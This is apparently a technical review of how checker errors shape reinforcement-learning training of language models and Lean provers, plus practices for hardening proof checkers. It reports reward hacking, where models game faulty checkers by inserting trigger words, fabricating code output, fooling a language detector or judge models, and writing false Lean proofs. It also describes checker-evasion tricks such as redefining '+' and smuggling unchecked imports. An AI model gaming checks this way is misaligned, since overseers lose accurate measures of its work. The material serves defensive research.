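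Longer names do no harm, but the result is worse if the checker rejects an important style of proof. A short time limit, for example, would discourage proofs that are slow to check, including some that the model can't replace with faster ones. If every proof the model can find has the rejected feature, no attempt earns a reward, so training has no accepted style to reinforce.

The accepted alternative also has to be common enough for training to reinforce it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a Lean prover with GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem. Among the correct proofs for each theorem, training usually made the most likely ones more likely but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. They treated Lean as a perfect checker, so they did not study false rejections, but their result suggests that a model may be slow to adopt an accepted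 style that it rarely uses.

False acceptances can teach a model to produce the feature that triggers them. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A systematic error may not be exploitable. For example, a kernel fault has no effect on training if triggering it requires an elaborate construction that the model never writes.

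The effect on training depends partly on whether the feature that triggers the wrong verdict can appear in a correct proof. Suppose a language model grading written proofs accepts any solution that contains a certain phrase. The model being trained can add the phrase and still solve the problem. But once every attempt contains the phrase, every attempt passes, so all the advantages are zero and the model stops improving. By contrast, the trick in DeepSeek's false proofs, which combined cardinals with `apply?`, replaces a real proof, so the more often a model uses it, the fewer correct proofs it writes.

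Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each attempt's advantage as if the checker were perfect, then average it over the attempts that contain the feature. A positive value means these attempts are correct more often than average. In their arithmetic experiments, the effect of an accepted phrase depended mainly on its conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training. Common phrases with a negative value were the most harmful, while rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear because correct answers became more frequent relative to them.

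A rare trick might not disappear so easily on hard theorems. A feature found only in faulty proofs has a conditional advantage of −1 if half of all attempts are correct, but only −0.14 if 2% are correct, because nearly all the other attempts are wrong too. With so few correct proofs, a single falsely accepted one may be the only attempt in its group to earn a reward. Egashira and colleagues did not test formal proofs, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended the mathematical analysis of random errors to exploitable ones.

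### Verdicts on single tactics

When a harness checks each tactic separately, a false rejection ends that branch of the search, so the proof states after that tactic cannot supply training examples. If the search finds another route to a proof, training reinforces that route instead.

Some methods also give each tactic its own reward, which can spread one wrong verdict over many steps. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the training program finds the first error in a failed proof and treats that tactic and all later ones as wrong. The justification is that steps built on an invalid step cannot be valid reasoning, which is true if the first error is real. But if the harness wrongly rejects the third tactic of a correct ten-tactic proof, the program marks eight correct tactics as wrong.

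Suppose the harness independently rejects 2% of correct tactics, and the program marks a rejected tactic and every tactic after it as wrong. In a correct ten-tactic proof, it would mark an average of 1.04 tactics wrong, or about 10%, which is five times the harness's own error rate. The first tactic would be marked wrong 2% of the time and the tenth 18% of the time. In Lean the errors would not be independent. For example, if the harness always rejected a correct tactic in a certain context, the program would mislabel everything after it each time the model used it there.

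## What happened when models were trained on faulty verdicts?

Random errors usually slowed training or lowered the final score by a few points. Errors that a model could reliably trigger sometimes did far more damage. In one experiment, a single such fault left a model with 0.6% accuracy on an arithmetic task, compared with 85.6% after training on correct verdicts. Nearly all of the evidence comes from verdicts on final answers and code. None of the 16 training studies that Gupta and Joshi compare in detail used a formal proof checker.

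### Flipping verdicts at random

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write Python programs. They treated the verdicts of a test suite as correct and flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
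|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost almost all its ability when J was slightly negative. The theory also predicts that the noisy runs with positive J would eventually catch up with the clean one, but the experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after two passes through the training problems.

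With J at 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula implies the opposite. Under that formula, once a model is nearly always right, its remaining mistakes disappear faster if the checker makes no false rejections. The model's low success rate, 12.8%, is a better explanation. At that rate, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs leaves about 52% of GRPO's training signal, while one that accepts 70% of wrong programs leaves about 23%.

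A larger model tolerated even more noise on mathematics problems. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. It kept about 95% of the improvement even though J was only 0.2. When the rewards were flipped for half of the questions, it learned nothing. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to format answers as expected, since 4.82% is a very low starting score.

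Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4 at that error rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. Tolerance to noise evidently depends on the model as well as the error rate.

### Whole groups or single attempts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the distribution of reversed verdicts matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, and the reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse all the verdicts on that group of attempts or none.

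With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average reward on 90 validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean result of 0.890. The loss was about two points at 30% and much larger at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues warn that their results do not establish a general threshold.

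Flipping the verdicts on single attempts did more damage than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, flipping single verdicts lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it by at most 0.9 points. Most of the single-attempt results come from one or two runs, but the arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect a difference. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength.

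The difference between flipping verdicts by group and flipping them individually is clearest on hard problems. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail. If the experimenter reverses the verdicts for the whole group, all eight pass, but the advantages are still zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong attempt passes. When exactly one does, it gets an advantage of about +2.6.

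Real checkers rarely reverse the verdicts on a whole group, which would mean accepting every wrong attempt at a problem and rejecting every correct one. The main experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary checker error a model can tolerate. Its noise also varied between encounters with the same problem, whereas a fault in a test suite or a Lean statement is present every time.

Other experiments found larger losses from random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts independently of one another, and scores fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. They left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. When they restored it in a short test, the score of the run with flipped verdicts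 rose by about six points, so part of the loss came from the training method.

Noise can also harm abilities that the training does not target. Gupta and Joshi report an example from *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after it was trained on noisy rewards for mathematics with no correction for the noise.

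### Errors that a model can trigger or avoid

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on a task where they could check every answer exactly. The models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows pass@1 on 500 new problems:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
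|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

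The two trigger words had such different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Training plateaued once nearly every attempt contained the word. With "python", the models wrote Python code they couldn't run and then made up its output, so training replaced the arithmetic with invented numbers.

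The same fault was harmless to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It never wrote "python" during training, so its results looked like those of a run with a perfect checker. When "python" earned a false pass only half of the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. When it earned one 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

A checker with a lower initial error rate did not always produce better results. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the models learned from the one-sided rule to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

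Systematic false rejections were much less harmful when the model could find a way to answer that the checker accepted. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo3-7B learned to fool the language detector with repetitive words. A model could not adapt in this way to a checker that rejects every answer in some area of mathematics.

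The researchers chose these faults themselves and used a simple task. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model, so the collapse is unlikely to have been an accident of one run. The experiments don't show how often real checkers have such faults.

### Checkers with their own errors

Rule-based answer checkers provide the best evidence on natural false rejections. Xu and colleagues had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and examined the answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of 226,000 such answers (38.5%) were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting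 differences.

Of the answers Prime Verifier rejected, 38.5% were correct. This differs from its false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejected. That rate was about 10% if Prime Verifier correctly accepted all of the roughly 774,000 other answers. It would be higher if many of those answers failed because they lacked the required format.

To correct these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that Prime Verifier rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard problems that had already caused false rejections. Adding TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other, compared with using Prime Verifier alone, and added only 6% to the training time.

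Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Scores on it rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Prime Verifier also scored those three, so it may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV and made the gain look smaller. The experiment shows that repairing false rejections can help on problems where they are common, but it provides little evidence of a large general benefit.

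Replacing rules with a language model can make training worse even if the new checker is more accurate on a fixed set of answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average but almost never accepted a wrong one. A fine-tuned model that wrote out its reasoning was more accurate, but the policy learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that its reward began to diverge from true accuracy near step 450. Applying rules first and using a model only for the answers they rejected did better, adding 2.3 points while increasing training time by 25.7%. A trained checker that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning was not exploited in the same way.

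The quality of the judging model can greatly affect the results of training. Plesner and colleagues replaced their test suite with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges evaluated programs from different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

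Some models stopped solving problems. In an experiment by Yulai Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94.26% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another experiment, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Weak tests for code had a much milder effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on the original MBPP tests, usually three per problem, with training on about a hundred generated tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 between the two setups. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps.

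The likely reason is that each gap in these tests was specific to one problem. A program that passes the weak tests for sorting a list won't pass the weak tests for counting vowels, whereas "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem. The stricter tests also reject some acceptable programs, so the two checkers differed less in quality than the number of disputed verdicts suggests.

A checking program can follow its rules perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels one by one, and from about step 250 the reward no longer tracked success at finding rules. With a stricter checker designed to catch this shortcut, the gap between reward and success at finding rules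 stayed near zero.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfectly reliable comparison gives wrong verdicts if the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with wrong answers the model itself had given (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, compared with training on correct references, this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

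The model trained with only wrong references did about as well as the untrained one on MATH-500 when each had a single attempt, but it fell behind as the number of attempts grew. On problems from the harder AIME and AMC competitions, the untrained model was ahead at almost every number of attempts. Rewarding correctly formatted answers, whether or not they were right, also gave better results than training with wrong references.

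The errors in these experiments were of a different kind from those in the paper by Plesner and colleagues, which is why the findings seem to contradict that paper's title. Calculating J for a single question shows why this difference matters. Suppose a model answers the question correctly 40% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 30%. If the reference contains that particular mistake, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. J is then −0.5 for this question, and training favours the mistake each time the question appears.

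If a tenth of the references are wrong in this way and the rest are right, the average J is still 0.85. Anyone measuring only the average would conclude that training was safe, even though it pushes the model in the wrong direction on a tenth of the questions. Randomly flipped verdicts with the same average J would push it in the right direction on every question. This supports Gupta and Joshi's view that most of the apparent contradictions in this literature come from treating different kinds of error as one.

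J does not explain everything. When all references are common mistakes, J is negative on every question, yet the model's single-attempt score on MATH-500 hardly changed. One reason may be that each mistake is specific to its question, so learning it does little harm elsewhere. The model can also learn useful habits from rewards for wrong answers, such as finishing with a properly formatted answer. Egashira and colleagues note that performance collapsed completely in the same study when the references were random. Since a model would almost never give a random reference as its answer, it would receive hardly any rewards and could not learn the format.

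Answers labeled wrong also need checking. When Zhu and Kang built their wrong references, 16.4% of the model's supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Researchers who don't recheck their wrong references may therefore train on less noise than they report and overstate how much noise a model can tolerate.

### Correcting for known error rates

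If an experimenter knows a checker's error rates, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues derive two such corrections. Their "backward" correction replaces the reward with one that is right on average. With a false-rejection rate a and a false-acceptance rate b, the adjusted reward for an observed reward r is

(r − b) / J.

This is the same calculation that recovers a true success rate from a noisy score. A correct attempt receives an average adjusted reward of (1 − a − b)/J = 1, and a wrong one receives (b − b)/J = 0. If a = 10% and b = 30%, the adjusted reward is about +1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. As J approaches zero, the adjusted rewards become very large in magnitude, and chance variation dominates the updates.

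GRPO would cancel this adjustment if the adjustment were made before rewards are compared within a group. Subtracting b from every reward also lowers the group's average by b, and dividing every reward by J also divides the standard deviation by J, so the advantages stay the same. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment after the comparison. Egashira and colleagues describe the adjustment's effect as essentially a change in the learning rate.

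The "forward" correction needs only the false-rejection rate, a. It gives each accepted attempt a weight of a and each rejected attempt a weight of a − 1. A correct attempt then has an average weight of (1 − a)a + a(a − 1) = 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as J is positive, training discourages wrong attempts and on average leaves correct ones alone. The false-acceptance rate affects only how strongly wrong attempts are discouraged.

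A small language model can estimate the false-rejection rate by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker was made to reject certain answer formats. With naturally occurring errors, the gain over an uncorrected rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points with a similar method that used labelled examples to estimate how often reward models were wrong.

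The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when they gave it the true error rates. It applies the same rates to every question, but a wrong reference makes the checker reject every correct answer to that question and doesn't affect the others. An adjustment based on the average can't identify which questions have wrong references. In that study, only rechecking the references helped. Nobody has tested either correction on false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. It is doubtful that either would work, because the false-acceptance rate can rise from near zero to almost 100% within a run, so an estimate from the start of training would soon be wrong.

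Occasional access to a correct checker helps more with some faults than with others. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker in every tenth training step and the faulty one in the rest. This turned most plateaus into delays, but the model trained with the "python" fault still collapsed unless the correct checker ran every second step. Even when this worked, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

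### Why random rewards improved some models

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about correctness, so experiments without a control are hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

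Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. A typical limit allows an increase of at most a fifth. A word with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, but the limit for a word at 90% would be 108%, so it never restricts that word. Random rewards raise and lower the probabilities of words equally often, and the limit holds back rare words more than common ones. Training could therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, including a code-like style of reasoning that often works.

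*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that the model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. With correct rewards, the Qwen model surpassed the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random or incorrect rewards brought at most small and unstable gains.

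Memorization may not fully explain the gains either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that two models improved on certain logic tasks with random rewards, and that the common factor was how well a model could already do the task. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Peter Chen and colleagues found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to explain the gains. These studies used different models, prompts and training settings, so the cause is still unclear.

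Two of the experiments on random flips included a control in which the verdicts carried no information. Under that condition, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing in the study by Lv and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points in the study by Rad and colleagues. The gains at lower error rates in those two studies therefore probably came from the informative part of the reward. Plesner and colleagues had no equally clean control. They never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block, so their model could still learn the required format even when half of the test verdicts were wrong.

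Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and these models may be unusual in improving with almost any reward. If faulty verdicts lower scores on an old benchmark only slightly, that may be the reason, or the verdicts may still have been good enough.

### What may carry over to formal proofs

No published controlled experiment appears to have varied a formal proof checker's error rates while training a prover. Xu and colleagues list theorem proving as future work, and Egashira and colleagues say their results need testing in formal reasoning.

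A few studies partly answer this question. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* compares time limits and provides direct evidence that false rejections can harm a prover, but only for proofs that are slow to check. DeepSeek's small prover and NanoProof both found invalid proofs that the checker accepted, but nobody trained a matching prover without the checking fault to measure the damage.

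*JURY-RL* (2026) used Lean to train models to give final answers. The most common answer among a model's attempts counted as correct only if a prover could prove it in Lean. About 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. One of the three models still averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained with correct reference answers. This suggests that training can work despite some errors in a Lean-based reward, but the researchers did not vary the error rate, and the models were not learning to write proofs.

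The experiments on answers and code are most useful when a fault in a Lean harness works in a similar way:

| Fault in the Lean harness | Similar fault in an experiment | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional crashes or timeouts on a busy machine | Random false rejections | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
| Rejection of short names where full names work | Rejection of English or of a formula marker | The models changed how they wrote their answers |
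| A mistranslated statement with an easy proof | Weak tests for a single programming problem | Inflated reward, little change on new problems |
| A trick that passes on many theorems | Acceptance of anything containing "python" | Near-total loss of accuracy |

The first two comparisons are fairly safe because they depend on how the training method treats rewards and very little on the subject. The third is weaker. A contradictory assumption is specific to one theorem, but a prover could learn to look for contradictions everywhere and so earn rewards on other faulty statements too.

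The last comparison shows a possible outcome, not necessarily the usual one. A prover can use a trick like DeepSeek's only on theorems where it works, and honest proofs of other theorems still earn rewards. The arithmetic checker, by contrast, accepted "python" on every problem, so the reward did not favour honest work once the word was common.

The error rates that models tolerated in these experiments do not carry over to theorems that a prover rarely solves. Models that solved a tenth or more of their problems from the start had a steady supply of correct attempts to learn from. When correct proofs are rare, even a low false-acceptance rate can mean that most rewards go to incorrect proofs.

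## How can a proof-checking environment be built and tested so that its verdicts hold?

A developer can find false rejections by submitting proofs known to be correct and seeing which ones fail. To prevent false acceptances, the harness can recheck every finished proof outside the environment where it was found and compare the statement it proves with a trusted copy. A reliable harness needs both checks, because rechecking can't recover a correct proof that the environment cut off halfway.

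### Finding false rejections

Five practices help against false rejections:

| Practice | What it catches | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter known correct proofs | Wrong context, unsupported syntax | One run for each new version of the harness | Exposed lean-gym's 21.1% |
| Run each proof in its original file | Short names that change meaning | Building the whole project the file belongs to | LeanDojo rejected only 1.4% of the same proofs |
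| Fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib | Valid proofs that an update would break | Faults in the old version remain | 247 of 23,092 attempts became invalid under a later Lean |
| Record timeouts and crashes separately and rerun them | Valid proofs that are slow to check | Extra machine time for a few attempts | 463 of 870 timed-out attempts were valid |
| Audit a sample of rejections | Causes that nobody thought to test for | Expert time or a slower second checker | 38.5% of the final answers that one checker rejected were correct |

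A team can keep the old version of Lean that its model learned and still recheck proofs strictly, although the kernel is then also the old one. The instructions for *SafeVerify* list editions for Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0 and 4.15.0, which match the published solutions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Kimina-Prover.

A harness should distinguish at least four outcomes: Lean accepted the proof, Lean rejected it, the check ran out of time or memory, or the check failed to run. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, similarly counts a crash or timeout as "declined" rather than as a wrong verdict.

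Strict checkers can also fail to run. In Rute's online discussion *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), comparator kept failing for one user with an error about an incompatible file header until they went back to an older version of Lean. Gross's *comparator* (2025) reports that the tool stopped with the message "unknown constant 'Eq'" in a very small test project. The tool's developer suspected that the cause was the code that replays proofs through the kernel. The online service described in Axiom Math's *comparator* supports only Lean 4.21.0, so valid code for another version may fail there.

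An audit of rejections can mislead a developer who looks only at the share that were mistaken, because the share of correct proofs rejected may be much higher. Suppose a harness accepts 2,000 of 10,000 attempts, and an audit of 200 randomly chosen rejections finds four correct proofs. That is 2% of the audited rejections, which implies about 160 correct proofs among all 8,000. If every accepted proof is correct, there are about 2,160 correct proofs in total, and the false-rejection rate is 7.4%. Because the audit found only four mistaken rejections, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 2% to 17%.

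### How many known proofs are enough?

If a harness wrongly rejects 1% of correct proofs, the chance that it accepts all of n randomly chosen correct proofs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So if 299 known proofs all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-rejection rate is below 1%. The same conclusion requires 473 proofs if one fails and 628 if two fail. If none fail, the 95% upper limit on the false-rejection rate is approximately 3/n.

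A harness with a true rejection rate of 0.5% meets the target, but it would still fail a 299-proof test 78% of the time by rejecting at least one proof. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a larger test from the start.

The calculation also assumes that the proofs are independent. Proofs from the same file share a context, so if the harness sets up that context correctly for one of them, it probably does so for the rest. With m proofs from each file and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n proofs count as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 300 proofs come from 30 files and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Taking one proof from each of 300 files is better. The same problem affects Ren and Li's result for Isabelle, where 11,984 blocks without a failure would put the limit at 0.025% if the blocks were independent, but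 they all came from one library.

Even a well-designed sample supports conclusions only about proofs like those in it. Mathlib's human proofs average about two tactics, for example, so they provide little evidence about errors that add up over long proofs. Models may also use tactics that human authors rarely use. A harness that passes the test on an idle machine may still hit time limits during training.

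The test set should include proofs that models wrote. A developer can take proofs that Lean has accepted as whole files and enter them into the environment one tactic at a time, under the same limits and load as in training. Proofs found by searching in the same environment are less useful because it has already accepted every step.

### Using false statements as controls

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), who wrote SafeVerify, proposes adding known false statements to the training problems to find faults that tests with damaged proofs miss. If the harness accepts a proof of a false statement, it has a fault, whatever the proof looks like. A variant adds both a statement and its negation and checks whether the harness ever accepts proofs of both.

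Jason Rute objected that a language model may not try to prove something obviously false, so false statements used as controls should look like ordinary problems. Faulty benchmark statements could be used for this. The programs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on FormalMath found 55 counterexamples, and a statement with a confirmed counterexample is false even if it looks like a normal exercise.

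The limit on false acceptances has to be far below 1%, because wrong attempts greatly outnumber correct ones on hard theorems. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 29,956 invalid attempts with none accepted. Training can supply that many. Each of DeepSeek's training steps had 8,192 attempts, and if 5% of those had been at false statements, 74 steps would have been enough. This calculation again assumes independent attempts, so it helps to use many different false statements.

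GasStationManager worries that discarding every model these controls catch may leave a team with models that avoid the controls but still exploit the fault elsewhere. It is safer to save the accepted proof, repair the checker and recheck earlier results. The harness can also give every attempt at a control zero reward, whatever the verdict. In GRPO, every advantage in that group of attempts is then zero, so the model learns nothing directly from the controls.

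Models can help choose which accepted proofs a person should inspect. GasStationManager showed DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4 without giving them access to Lean, and both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. But both also called a different DeepSeek proof invalid when it had passed the proof checkers, so their verdicts would be a poor basis for rewards.

### What lean4checker, SafeVerify and comparator check

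A kernel recheck and a list of axioms are not enough. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows why with a two-line file:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication of natural numbers, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0. The proof of that statement is valid, and it passes Lean's build command, `#print axioms` and lean4checker. To detect the change, a checker has to compare the theorem with a statement supplied by someone other than the proof's author.

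The three main tools for rechecking proofs differ in what they cover:

| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the proof through the kernel again | Yes | Yes | Yes, through several kernels if required |
| Rechecks imported results | With the `--fresh` option | No | Yes |
| Compares the theorem with the one set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts axioms | No | Yes | Yes |
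| Protects against code that runs during compilation | No | No | Yes |

lean4checker replays the proofs in Lean's compiled files through the kernel. It assumes that these files have a valid format, and it doesn't ask whether a particular theorem exists.

SafeVerify takes two compiled files, a target with `sorry` in place of the proofs and a submission that should fill them in. It first replays both through the kernel. For each item in the target, it then looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`. Finally, it rejects the submission if it uses an axiom other than the three standard ones or contains a definition marked `partial` or `unsafe`.

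SafeVerify does not check imported files, so a submission could import a second file full of unchecked theorems, as Mario Carneiro pointed out in Rute's discussion. A harness can prevent this by accepting only one file and controlling what it imports. Code in a submission can also alter other files while Lean compiles it, so another page on *SafeVerify* suggests compiling in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the machine.

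Comparator has this protection built in. According to its instructions, *Comparator*, the user supplies a trusted challenge file that states the theorems, and the tool then works as follows:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as data that another program can read.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that the theorems in both files have the same statements, including every definition those statements use.
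4. It checks that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and any other kernels the user has enabled.

Comparator uses the export so that it never loads the solution's compiled file into its own process. Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, so a specially made file could compromise the program that reads it.

The Lean Language Reference lists what a user still has to trust when checking a proof with comparator. The challenge must match what its author meant, the sandbox must be secure, comparator itself must be correct, and no error may affect all the kernels at once. The user must also not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge.

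A mistake in the challenge can be hard to see. If an author mistypes a variable's name, Lean may treat the misspelled name as an extra variable and compile the file without an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, the feature that allows this, in benchmark files.

Comparator also can't judge the answer when a problem asks for one as well as a proof. In an example from its instructions, a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the author wants "true" or "false". A solver can instead answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one line. A person or another program has to check such answers.

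### How lean-eval uses comparator

lean-eval is a public benchmark of hard mathematical problems, most of which already have a known proof in ordinary language. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* accepts any solution that is correct and passes comparator, however unreadable it is.

In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark author writes each statement once, and a program creates a separate folder for every problem, containing the trusted challenge and a fixed file that links it to the solver's work. Solvers write their proofs only in a submission file and its helper files. A problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the solution, and the test requires both Lean's own kernel and nanoda. Before comparator starts, the harness removes the solver's folders from the program search path so that a submission can't substitute its own checker.

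lean-eval also guards against some false rejections. The checker and export program come with the same release of Lean, which prevents the mismatches that affected early users, and a command tests the installation on a starter problem. Solvers can use either of two Lean versions, each with its own fixed version of Mathlib. Automated tests confirm that the problems compile in both, but they don't compare what the statements mean in each version. Every result therefore records the Lean version and the exact version of the benchmark.

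The service archives each new submission before checking it. If somebody later finds a kernel fault, the operators can check the old submissions again.

### What independent kernels add

Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean (which its developers have partly verified), and the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron. For untrusted proofs, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator's `--paranoid` option, which uses several of these kernels.

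In its November 2026 round, the Lean Kernel Arena tested 36 kernels on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine kernels accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but the tests include known faults that developers have since fixed, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered faults. Kumar also demonstrated in July that a single proof can exploit different errors in two kernels.

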